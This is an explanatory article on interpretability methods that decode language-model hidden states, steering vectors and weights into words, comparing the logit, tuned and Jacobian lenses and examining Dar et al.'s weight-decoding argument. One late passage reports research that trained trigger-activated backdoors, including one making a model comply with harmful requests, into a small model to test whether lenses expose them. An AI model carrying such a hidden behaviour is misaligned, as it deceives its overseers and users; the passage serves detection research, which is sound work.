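# Decoding a language model's hidden vectors into words, and whether those words explain what the vectors do

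## How does a language model turn a hidden vector into words?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To compute these probabilities, the model uses vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand numbers long. People can't read a vector by looking at it, but the model's last step multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix to get one score for each word in its vocabulary. A researcher can decode a vector from anywhere else in the model by multiplying it by the same matrix and seeing which words score highest.

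Researchers disagree about how much the resulting words explain. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Guy Dar and colleagues proposed decoding a model's learned parameters into words, as well as the vectors it computes. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues extracted vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. They decoded these vectors and concluded that the words do not account for what the vectors do. Both groups studied transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, and their disagreement depends on how a transformer adds up its vectors.

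### A running sum

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, according to the blogger nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues used in many of their experiments, has 28 layers.

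Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. In the notation of Todd and colleagues:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position after layer ℓ. The feed-forward block outputs m_ℓ, and attention head j outputs a_ℓj. Unrolling the equation from the last layer back to the first shows that the final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

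*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper treats it as a channel for passing information between layers, since it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The paper also reports that the embedding and unembedding matrices of large models mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free to carry information between layers.

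### From the sum to a probability

To predict the next token, the model normalises the final hidden state at the last position. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Llama models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add an offset, and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. Both methods bring long and short vectors to a comparable size.

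Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · LN(h)

A logit is a token's raw score. It is the dot product of the token's row with the normalised hidden state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

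p(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_s exp(logit_s)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits by the same amount doesn't change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can.

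The words that come out of the unembedding matrix, W_U, are candidates for the next token, and they need not describe what the vector is about. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting W_U to undo the embedding, even though its name suggests that it does. A model with no layers would embed a token and immediately unembed it. To predict well, it would have to favor the tokens that usually follow, so the vector for "Barack" should give a high score to "Obama".

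### A toy example

An example with three tokens and vectors of three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. It uses the vector (1, 0, 3) and leaves out normalisation for now.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score of (1, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0, 0) | 2·1 + 0·0 + 0·3 = 2 |
| Rome | (0, 2, 0) | 0·1 + 2·0 + 0·3 = 0 |
| dog | (−1, −1, 0) | −1·1 − 1·0 + 0·3 = −1 |

The vector decodes to "Paris". If it were the final hidden state, softmax would give Paris 84%, Rome 11% and dog 4%.

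The third coordinate is the largest number in the vector, but it does not affect the scores because every row of the matrix has a zero in that position. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −50) would produce the same three scores, although a later layer that responded to the third coordinate could treat them very differently.

GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix has such a blind spot, even though one might expect its 50,257 rows to pick up every direction in a space of only 768 dimensions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) sorted the directions of the stream by how strongly W_U amplifies them and found that the amplification drops almost to zero around the 755th. They also found a few neurons in the final layer, called entropy neurons, whose output lies almost entirely in these last directions. These neurons have large weights and still affect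 the model's predictions, through normalisation. When the researchers froze the normalisation scale, the neurons' effect on the model's loss (its prediction error) shrank, in some cases to a small fraction. Freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect of randomly chosen neurons.

The toy vector behaves the same way when RMSNorm is applied with all gains set to one. The vector (1, 0, 0) then gives Paris a probability of 96%, and (1, 0, 3) gives it 65%. The extra coordinate makes the vector longer, so normalisation divides every entry by a larger number and the scores move closer together. The ranking stays the same, so a list of the top decoded words would not show the change.

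In real models, the blind directions still affect the logits slightly, and Xu shows that this small effect can matter. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu altered the final hidden state within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These alterations moved the logits less than random ones of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates lies in those directions. So a component with little effect on the logits as a whole may still determine whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass" as the place the milk goes.

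### Hidden states, added vectors and weights

Researchers decode several kinds of vector, and the resulting words mean something different in each case.

A hidden state is the whole running sum at one position for one prompt. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and W_U to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This gives the probabilities the model would assign to every possible next token if the remaining layers added nothing.

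When a researcher adds a vector to a hidden state, the vector's scores are added to the existing logits. Suppose the toy model's final hidden state is (0, 0.5, 0). The scores for Paris, Rome and dog are 0, 1 and −0.5, so the model predicts Rome. Adding (1, 0, 3) gives (1, 0.5, 3), with scores 2, 1 and −1.5, so the model now predicts Paris. The scores have changed by 2, 0 and −1, which are the added vector's own scores. If Rome had started five points ahead of Paris, the same vector would have changed the scores by the same amounts, but the model would still have predicted Rome.

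Weight vectors are model parameters, so they stay the same for every prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that a feed-forward block's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation on the current input. Decoding one of these vectors shows which tokens the neuron promotes when its activation is positive, but not which prompts activate the neuron or how strongly.

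An added vector or a weight vector never passes through the final normalisation on its own, so researchers must choose whether to apply it. The simplest definition of decoded tokens omits it and takes the tokens that score highest when W_U multiplies the vector directly. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) applies RMSNorm first. RMSNorm's division by a positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but its learned gains can change it, so the two procedures sometimes produce different lists of tokens.

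### Adding a vector to a running model

To test how a vector v affects a model's behaviour, researchers run the model up to some layer, replace the hidden state h with h + v, run the remaining layers as usual and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. Decoding v into words involves no such test. A vector added to change what a model does is called a steering vector.

Todd and colleagues first gave GPT-J prompts that listed pairs of opposites and ended with a new word, and they averaged the hidden states at the last token after layer 12. When they added this average to the hidden state on a zero-shot prompt, which contained a query word and no examples, GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. They got better results with what they call a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of a small set of attention heads, ten in GPT-J, that matter most for tasks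 of this kind.

The running sum shows how an added vector can reach the output. Compare the final hidden state with and without the intervention. The difference consists of v itself, which the stream has carried along, plus any changes in what the later layers added in response to v. Leaving normalisation aside:

change in logits = W_U · v + W_U · (changes in the later layers' outputs)

The first term is the direct effect, and it is the only one that decoding v computes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define a component's total effect as the effect of changing its output and letting everything downstream react. Its direct effect is the effect of the same change when every other component is held at its value from the original run. They show that unembedding a component's output approximates its direct effect, provided that the normalisation scale stays at its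 original value. A vector added at an earlier token has no direct effect on the final prediction, because it can reach that prediction only through attention heads.

The direct and total effects can differ widely. McGrath and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect by unembedding its output, and its total effect by replacing that output with one from a different prompt. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. Early layers had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, while the effect of very late layers was almost entirely direct. When the researchers replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. These experiments removed information, and a model may not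 react the same way when someone inserts a vector. Still, the results are good reason to doubt that the direct effect is a reliable estimate of the total effect, especially in early layers.

### Decoded tokens and promoted tokens

An added vector therefore comes with two lists of words. The decoded tokens come from multiplying the vector by W_U. The promoted tokens are those whose probability rises most once the vector is in place and the model has run to the end. Todd and colleagues measure the rise for a token w as a difference of log probabilities:

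Δ log p(w) = log p(w, with v added) − log p(w, without v)

The decoded list depends only on the vector and the unembedding, while the promoted list also depends on the prompt and the layer where the vector is inserted.

If the later layers contributed little, decoding a hidden vector directly would give largely the same words as running it through those layers first. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly treats the path from hidden state to logits as approximately linear, so that a steering direction's projection through the unembedding determines what the direction does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports evidence against this view. Its function vectors reliably produce the right answers but decode to word fragments with no evident connection to the task.

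A list of decoded words can look sensible without accounting for the change in behaviour. The function vector that Todd and colleagues took from country-and-capital prompts decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. These are all capitals, so the list reveals something about the task. But a model that has to answer for Kenya needs Nairobi, and a vector that only raised the scores of those five cities would make its answer worse. Even a match between the lists would not show that the decoded words explain the change, since later layers could be mostly responsible for promoting the words that the vector decodes to. The decoded words explain the intervention only if someone who knew just those words could predict what the model does on a new prompt.

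## What do you see when you decode the middle layers of a model?

Hidden states from the middle of a model are a good first test of decoding because researchers can compare the decoded words with the model's final prediction. In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist applied the output step of the largest version of GPT-2 to the hidden states after each of the model's 48 layers. The input was the abstract of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

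### What GPT-2's layers decoded to

In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes a simple guess at the next word and sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right kind, and then better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and the model later settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the right word was "billion". The model's final prediction usually ranked high already by the middle layers.

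One of the exceptions was a prompt that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. The model must have stored the word in a usable form somewhere, but for most of the network it did not show in the decoded hidden state at the position where GPT-2 predicted it.

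The decoded words also looked very little like the input. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the starting vector decodes to roughly the input token. After the first layer, though, the reading was already closer to the final output than to the input, a sudden jump rather than a gradual change from the current token to the next one. In an addendum, nostalgebraist noted that the jump looked much smaller when measured from the input's side, and that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

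### Why the output step works on earlier layers

A model could make the same predictions as GPT-2 while rotating all its vectors at every layer and undoing the rotations at the end. Its middle layers would then decode to gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not work this way. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the model can easily learn to leave a vector mostly unchanged. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

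Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, later found support for this account in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. In every layer, at least 95% of the updates to the hidden state pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error. The alignment was weak, but much stronger than it would be for random vectors. When they deleted the layers one at a time, only removing the first seriously hurt the model's performance. So the layers seem to refine a prediction bit by bit, but small changes in how a model stores information can still add up to a large change over 32 layers.

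### Where the logit lens fails

The method works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with little success. A variant that kept the model's last layer in place helped only partly. With it, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. So nostalgebraist's observation from GPT-2 that the input vanishes at once does not hold for transformers in general.

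Even readings that look sensible can be systematically off. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_t p(t) · log₂( p(t) / q(t) )

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical. If p is certain of a word and q gives it one chance in sixteen, the divergence is 4 bits. An unbiased lens could be wrong at individual positions, but averaged over a long text it would give each token the same probability as the final layer does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average predictions diverged from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore become more probable between two layers because the lens's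 bias shrinks, and not because of anything those layers computed.

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The first is that the logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing, when the average of their outputs may be far from zero and the model may rely on it as a constant. The second is representational drift, meaning that different layers represent the same feature differently. They measured drift by comparing how the entries of hidden states vary together at each layer. In Pythia 12B, two entries with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When those two are removed, similarity falls smoothly as layers get farther apart.

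The toy model from the previous section can illustrate drift. Suppose an early layer stores "the answer is Paris" in the third coordinate, and a later layer copies it to the first coordinate, which W_U uses for Paris. The early hidden state (0, 0, 3) then scores zero for every token, so the logit lens cannot show the information it contains.

Techniques built on the logit lens also work unevenly across models. DoLa, for instance, compares a model's final prediction with logit-lens predictions from earlier layers to make its answers more factual. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa and two other steering methods across 36 models from 14 families. Several families showed no improvement or got worse, even after considerable tuning.

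### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction that they call the tuned lens. Before the usual output step, it applies an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ · h + b_ℓ)

Each layer ℓ has its own matrix A_ℓ and constant b_ℓ. The matrix can correct for drift, and the constant can add the average of what the later layers would add. In the toy model, a matrix could move the third coordinate into the first, turning (0, 0, 3) into (3, 0, 0), which gives Paris a score of 6.

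To train the lens, the researchers run the model on ordinary text and record its final probabilities at each position. They then compute the lens's probabilities from the hidden state at layer ℓ and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reduce the KL divergence between the two, keeping the model's own weights fixed. The map starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as a logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a machine with eight graphics processors can train the lenses for all of a model's layers in under an hour.

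The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and with far less bias, across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters and included BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger when the two layers' hidden states were less alike (rank correlation −0.78), as expected if the matrices correct for drift.

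The readings can also reveal unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine sets of test questions, with and without an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer. They then fed the lens's readings from all layers to a standard outlier detector. On the movie-review sentiment questions, the detector separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly with the tuned lens and much less reliably with the logit lens. But a simple distance measure on the undecoded hidden states did as well or better on eight of the nine sets, so detecting the inserted instruction does not require decoding into words.

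### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A trained probe can predict a model's output from features that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They define the influence of a direction v on the lens as the average change in the lens's output after erasing v:

influence(v) = average of KL( lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased) )

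Erasing v means replacing the hidden state's component along v with its average value over many texts, because setting it to zero could produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally encounters. Causal basis extraction uses an optimiser to search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

They then erased the same directions from the hidden states of the running model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of a direction on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

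Two effects can be equally large and still favour different words, so the researchers also compared which words the effects favoured. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from another text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This experiment comes close to testing whether decoded words predict the effect of an intervention. But the inserted components came from the model's own processing of real text, while a steering vector may produce a hidden state that would never otherwise occur.

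### What a learned correction can add

Belrose and colleagues train the lens to match the model's own output rather than the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts the model lacks. But the lens can still learn to compute what later layers compute. Suppose the toy model's third coordinate means "the question is about France", and a later layer looks up the capital. If most questions about France in the training text ask for its capital, the lens will learn to turn that coordinate into "Paris". It will then show "Paris" before the model has looked it up. Causal basis extraction would not expose the mistake, because the model does depend on the third coordinate.

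*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top word from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until 58%, and then "Mars" followed by "red". "Mars" appeared lower down the tuned lens's list at some layers, but the predicted answer kept it from the top.

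In roughly the first third of the network, the correction was almost entirely the constant b_ℓ. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave nearly the same readings. Since b_ℓ is the same for every prompt, the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens in these layers does not depend on the text the model is processing.

This finding affects how to interpret a result in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which applied tuned lenses to four open models. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. Roughly 60–80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. The researchers conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

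They also checked whether their lens had created the pattern. When they retrained it with the token "the" counting a thousand times less, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. They also found that the tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the final layer's, but a lens that ignored the prompt and always gave each word's overall frequency would match those averages too. Neither check rules out that the constant supplies the common words, although the evidence that it does comes from a different model.

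The case for tuned lenses is stronger in the middle layers, where Gupta and colleagues checked one by intervening on the model. They gave a model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D and replaced its hidden state with one from a question about sentiment. When they replaced it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they replaced it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens correctly indicated where this switch would happen for three of the four models, but failed on Llama 3-8B.

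For an added vector v, the constant cancels out. Leaving normalisation aside, the change in the tuned lens's scores is

W_U · (A_ℓ(h + v) + b_ℓ) − W_U · (A_ℓ h + b_ℓ) = W_U · A_ℓ · v

In layers where A_ℓ is close to the identity, as in the early part of Sonnet 4.5, this is nearly the same as decoding v directly, so a tuned lens would do little to improve the words decoded from a steering vector.

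### The logit lens on recent models

Gurnee and colleagues also made the most thorough recent comparison of decoding methods. It includes their own alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the layers after ℓ with a matrix J_ℓ. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here show how a small change in each entry of a hidden state at layer ℓ changes each entry of the final hidden states at the same position and later ones. J_ℓ is the average of these tables over a thousand passages of text. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens.

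Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens is derived from the effects of changing a hidden state and isn't trained to predict the output. For an added vector v, W_U · J_ℓ · v includes an estimate of how the later layers respond, which direct decoding leaves out. The estimate is an average over many contexts and is most accurate for small changes, so it may be wrong for a strong steering vector on a particular prompt.

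The comparison used six kinds of prompt for which the researchers knew an intermediate word that the model had to work out but would not output next. They recorded how high each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt where the next token was just a full stop or a line break. The typical readings changed with depth:

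| Share of layers passed | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | noise | no meaningful reading | noise |
| 38–58% | mostly noise | predicted output | some intermediate words |
| 62–92% | intermediate words | predicted output | intermediate words |
| Last few layers | next token | next token | next token |

The researchers then erased or swapped the directions that each lens assigns to the intermediate words. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing either other lens's direction. Swapping one intermediate word's direction for another's also changed the final answer more often with the Jacobian lens. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best. How well a lens predicts a model's output is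 therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the directions that produce that output.

Gurnee and colleagues tested their own method, using only intermediate concepts that fit in a single token. They still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, because it captures much of the same content in the later layers.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a separate group (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) got more mixed results when decoding directions instead of whole hidden states, which is closer to decoding a steering vector. They trained backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They then decoded the main directions in which this training had changed the weights and looked for words naming the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave those words a better median rank across layers than the logit lens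 in 10 of 12 settings, and a refined version improved the overall rank in all 12. When they decoded differences between hidden states, both versions helped with backdoors that produced a fixed reply or brought up a topic, but not with one that made the model comply with harmful requests.

What you see also depends on the model's design. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares three models told to think of a sport without naming it. In a middle layer of one model, the Jacobian lens gave the unspoken sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation. In Huginn-0125, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens showed the right word throughout, though weakly.

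Tuned lenses have not brought consistent gains on newer tasks. *LatentLens* (2026) reports results for four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. A tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing and did worse for the other three. In an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to tuned lenses much affected its results.

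Some researchers now limit what they infer from the logit lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses it only on the last ten layers and does not treat the readings as causal evidence. Others rely on it more, for example to predict where steering will work, and some try tuned lenses on function vectors.

In the middle layers, the logit lens seems to miss information more often than it shows information that isn't there. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets the model continue from there. Across 8,864 reasoning steps by three models, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle depth on whether the hidden state already held the correct answer. In essentially all the remaining cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit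 lens did not. Patchscopes runs the hidden state through more of the model, so the model may have worked out some of those answers during that second run. Even so, a meaningless logit-lens reading from a middle layer is weak evidence that the model has not yet found the answer.

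## What did Dar et al. (2023) argue, and what does their evidence show?

Researchers could describe a model without running it on any text by decoding its weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) decoded a sample of GPT-2's value vectors, the fixed vectors that neurons in a feed-forward block add to the residual stream. They had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each vector. The students matched 37% of these tokens to a concept, such as drinks or pronouns, compared with 16% of the tokens for random vectors.

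*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* extends the idea of decoding vectors into words beyond value vectors to all of a transformer's weight matrices.

### Rewriting weights as scores over words

Value vectors are easy to decode into words because the model adds them to the residual stream. Multiplying one by the unembedding matrix therefore gives its direct effect on the logits. Most other weights act on the stream through dot products between a hidden state and a weight vector. Because these weights are never added to the stream, Dar and colleagues needed another reason to think that they also correspond to words.

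Their notation writes hidden states as rows and uses an embedding matrix E with one column for each token. GPT-2's embedding matrix is also its unembedding matrix, so hE is the same list of scores as W_U · h. A right inverse of E is a matrix E′ that turns the scores back into the original vector:

E E′ = I

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A right inverse exists if every direction in the hidden state affects at least one score. The toy model's matrix has none, because the hidden state's third coordinate affects no score and so can't be recovered from the scores.

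Multiplying by I changes nothing, so Dar and colleagues insert it into the inner product of a hidden state h and a weight vector w:

h · w = h (E E′) w = (hE) · (E′w)

Apart from normalisation, hE is the list of scores that the logit lens shows. E′w is a second list with one number per token. The inner product is now the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of each token's score in the first list times its number in the second. Dar et al. argue that if people can read the first list as words, they should be able to read the second one too.

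In a feed-forward block, each neuron has a key as well as a value. The inner product of the key with the block's input determines how active the neuron is. If a key's list has large numbers for the names of months, the neuron should become active when the hidden state gives those names high scores.

Attention heads need two matrices. W_QK determines how much each position attends to each earlier one, and W_VO determines what the head adds to the stream as a result. For positions i and j, leaving out a scaling factor:

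attention score = h_i W_QK h_jᵀ

head output at i = Σ_j (attention weight on j) · h_j W_VO

Dar et al. insert E E′ next to each hidden state and decode the head's output with E. This turns both matrices into tables with a row and a column for every token. For example, an entry in the W_VO table might show how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to a position whose hidden state gives "France" a high score.

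| Weights | What they determine | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | what a neuron adds to the stream | vE | vE |
| Feed-forward key k | how active the neuron is | kE′ᵀ | kE |
| W_QK | where a head attends | E′ W_QK E′ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E |
| W_VO | what the head adds to the stream | E′ W_VO E | Eᵀ W_VO E |

Each of these head matrices is the product of two smaller ones: W_Q and W_K give W_QK, while W_V and W_O give W_VO. Dar and colleagues decode the individual vectors in these smaller matrices by multiplying them by E, as they do with keys and values.

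The algebra alone can't show that the resulting word lists mean anything, because it works for any matrix with a right inverse, including almost any random matrix of the same shape. E also has infinitely many right inverses, since it has far more columns than rows, and different ones can produce different word lists for the same key.

The argument therefore depends on hidden states being readable as words at every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the main limitation of decoding with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens gives poor readings in early layers and in models such as GPT-Neo, which shows that the assumption often fails.

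The derivation also leaves out biases and LayerNorm. Dar and colleagues say that LayerNorm can be ignored because it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is only roughly true because its mean subtraction, gains and offsets can also change the direction. In their experiments, they applied LayerNorm when decoding hidden states, which made the words easier to interpret, but left it out when decoding weights.

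### Why the transpose replaces the inverse

The identity above uses all 50,257 entries of both lists, but a person will read only the top few. Dar and colleagues therefore wanted an E′ that still works after most entries have gone. They call this property keep-k robust invertibility:

keep_k(xE) · keep_k(E′y) ≈ x · y

The function keep_k leaves the k entries with the largest absolute values unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The standard right inverse, the pseudo-inverse, does badly on this test. To see how that can happen, suppose there are two tokens, whose columns in E are (10, 0) and (0, 0.1), and let x and y both be (1, 1), so that their inner product is 2.

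| Choice of E′ | xE | E′y | Product, all entries | Product, top entry of each list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | 2 | 0 |
| Transpose Eᵀ | (10, 0.1) | (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100 |

The pseudo-inverse undoes E, so it magnifies whatever E shrinks. Its largest entry is for the token that E scores lowest, and the two shortened lists share no tokens. Using the transpose instead gives a product 50 times too large, but shortening the lists hardly changes that product. For GPT-2 Small, the pseudo-inverse must enormously magnify the directions that the unembedding almost ignores.

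The transpose gives more weight to the directions that E amplifies most, so it is accurate only if E amplifies all directions about equally. Earlier research had found that embedding matrices don't do this, but Dar and colleagues argue that GPT-2's matrix comes close enough.

Dar et al. tested the transpose and the pseudo-inverse on 300 random vectors, keeping 1,000 tokens, and used cosine similarity, which ignores overall scale, to measure how well the shortened products matched the true ones. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. With 10 to 500 tokens, the transpose also did better for random vectors and for GPT-2 medium's value vectors, while the two were similar for hidden states. The transpose got worse as the token lists grew longer, and with the full vocabulary the pseudo-inverse is exact by definition. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse's score fluctuated but was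 usually higher. Dar et al. still recommend the transpose for that model because it is more predictable.

Using the transpose weakens the link to the derivation, because Eᵀ isn't a right inverse of E. Dar and colleagues also give a justification that needs no inverse. The list kE contains the inner product of a key with every token's embedding, so it shows which tokens the key would respond to if it received their embeddings directly. But only the first layer receives anything close to a bare embedding, so how a key in layer 20 would respond to the embedding of "July" may reveal little about what activates it in practice.

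### Word lists from GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 345 million parameters and 384 attention heads. Dar and colleagues computed the W_VO table for every head, looked at the highest entries, and presented 50 pairs of tokens for each head they selected. One head's pairs consist mostly of Canadian places and institutions, such as Winnipeg, Ottawa and the RCMP. Another links women's names to words such as "actresses" and "heroine", and a third links prepositions to nouns that often follow them, as in "on behalf". The W_QK tables had similar patterns, including heads for legal terms and for numbers, which Dar shows in an explainer of the paper.

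These examples show that some heads have readable tables, but not how common such heads are. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so 50 pairs are a tiny sample from one extreme. For some lists, the researchers also removed pairs of identical tokens, or kept only tokens that appear in a collection of film reviews. Some of the chosen lists still mix related pairs with seemingly unrelated ones. In the first version of *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, the list for one head in layer 12 pairs "perished" with "died", but also "enough" with "CHO" and "EY" with "chart".

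Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, raise two further objections to interpreting a head from its highest-scoring token pairs. First, tokens with long embedding vectors get high scores whatever the head does. Second, the top pairs may cover only a few input tokens, and so describe only a small part of the head's behaviour. For example, 45 of the 50 pairs listed for Dar and colleagues' British-spelling head contain "Whilst".

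Elhelo and Geva first find the tokens whose embeddings W_VO magnifies most, relative to their original length, and then take the highest-scoring pairs for those tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs have almost no overlap with the simple top pairs (an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the lists in Dar and colleagues' paper depend heavily on how the researchers sampled the tables. But when Elhelo and Geva had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the pairs for every head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, it identified an operation for 62% of the heads, so readable heads are common even if the original examples were hand-picked. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) replaces pairs with a measure of how much of each token's unembedding vector lies in the small subspace that a head reads from or writes to.

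Dar and colleagues selected example feed-forward neurons by comparing the top 100 tokens of each neuron's key and value, and keeping the neurons whose two lists overlapped by at least 15%. About 5% of neurons met this threshold, or roughly 5,000 of the 98,304 in GPT-2 medium. Random examples from this group often had a clear topic, such as months, media or organs. But this rule is more likely to select neurons with a clear topic, so we can't learn much from the examples about the other 95%.

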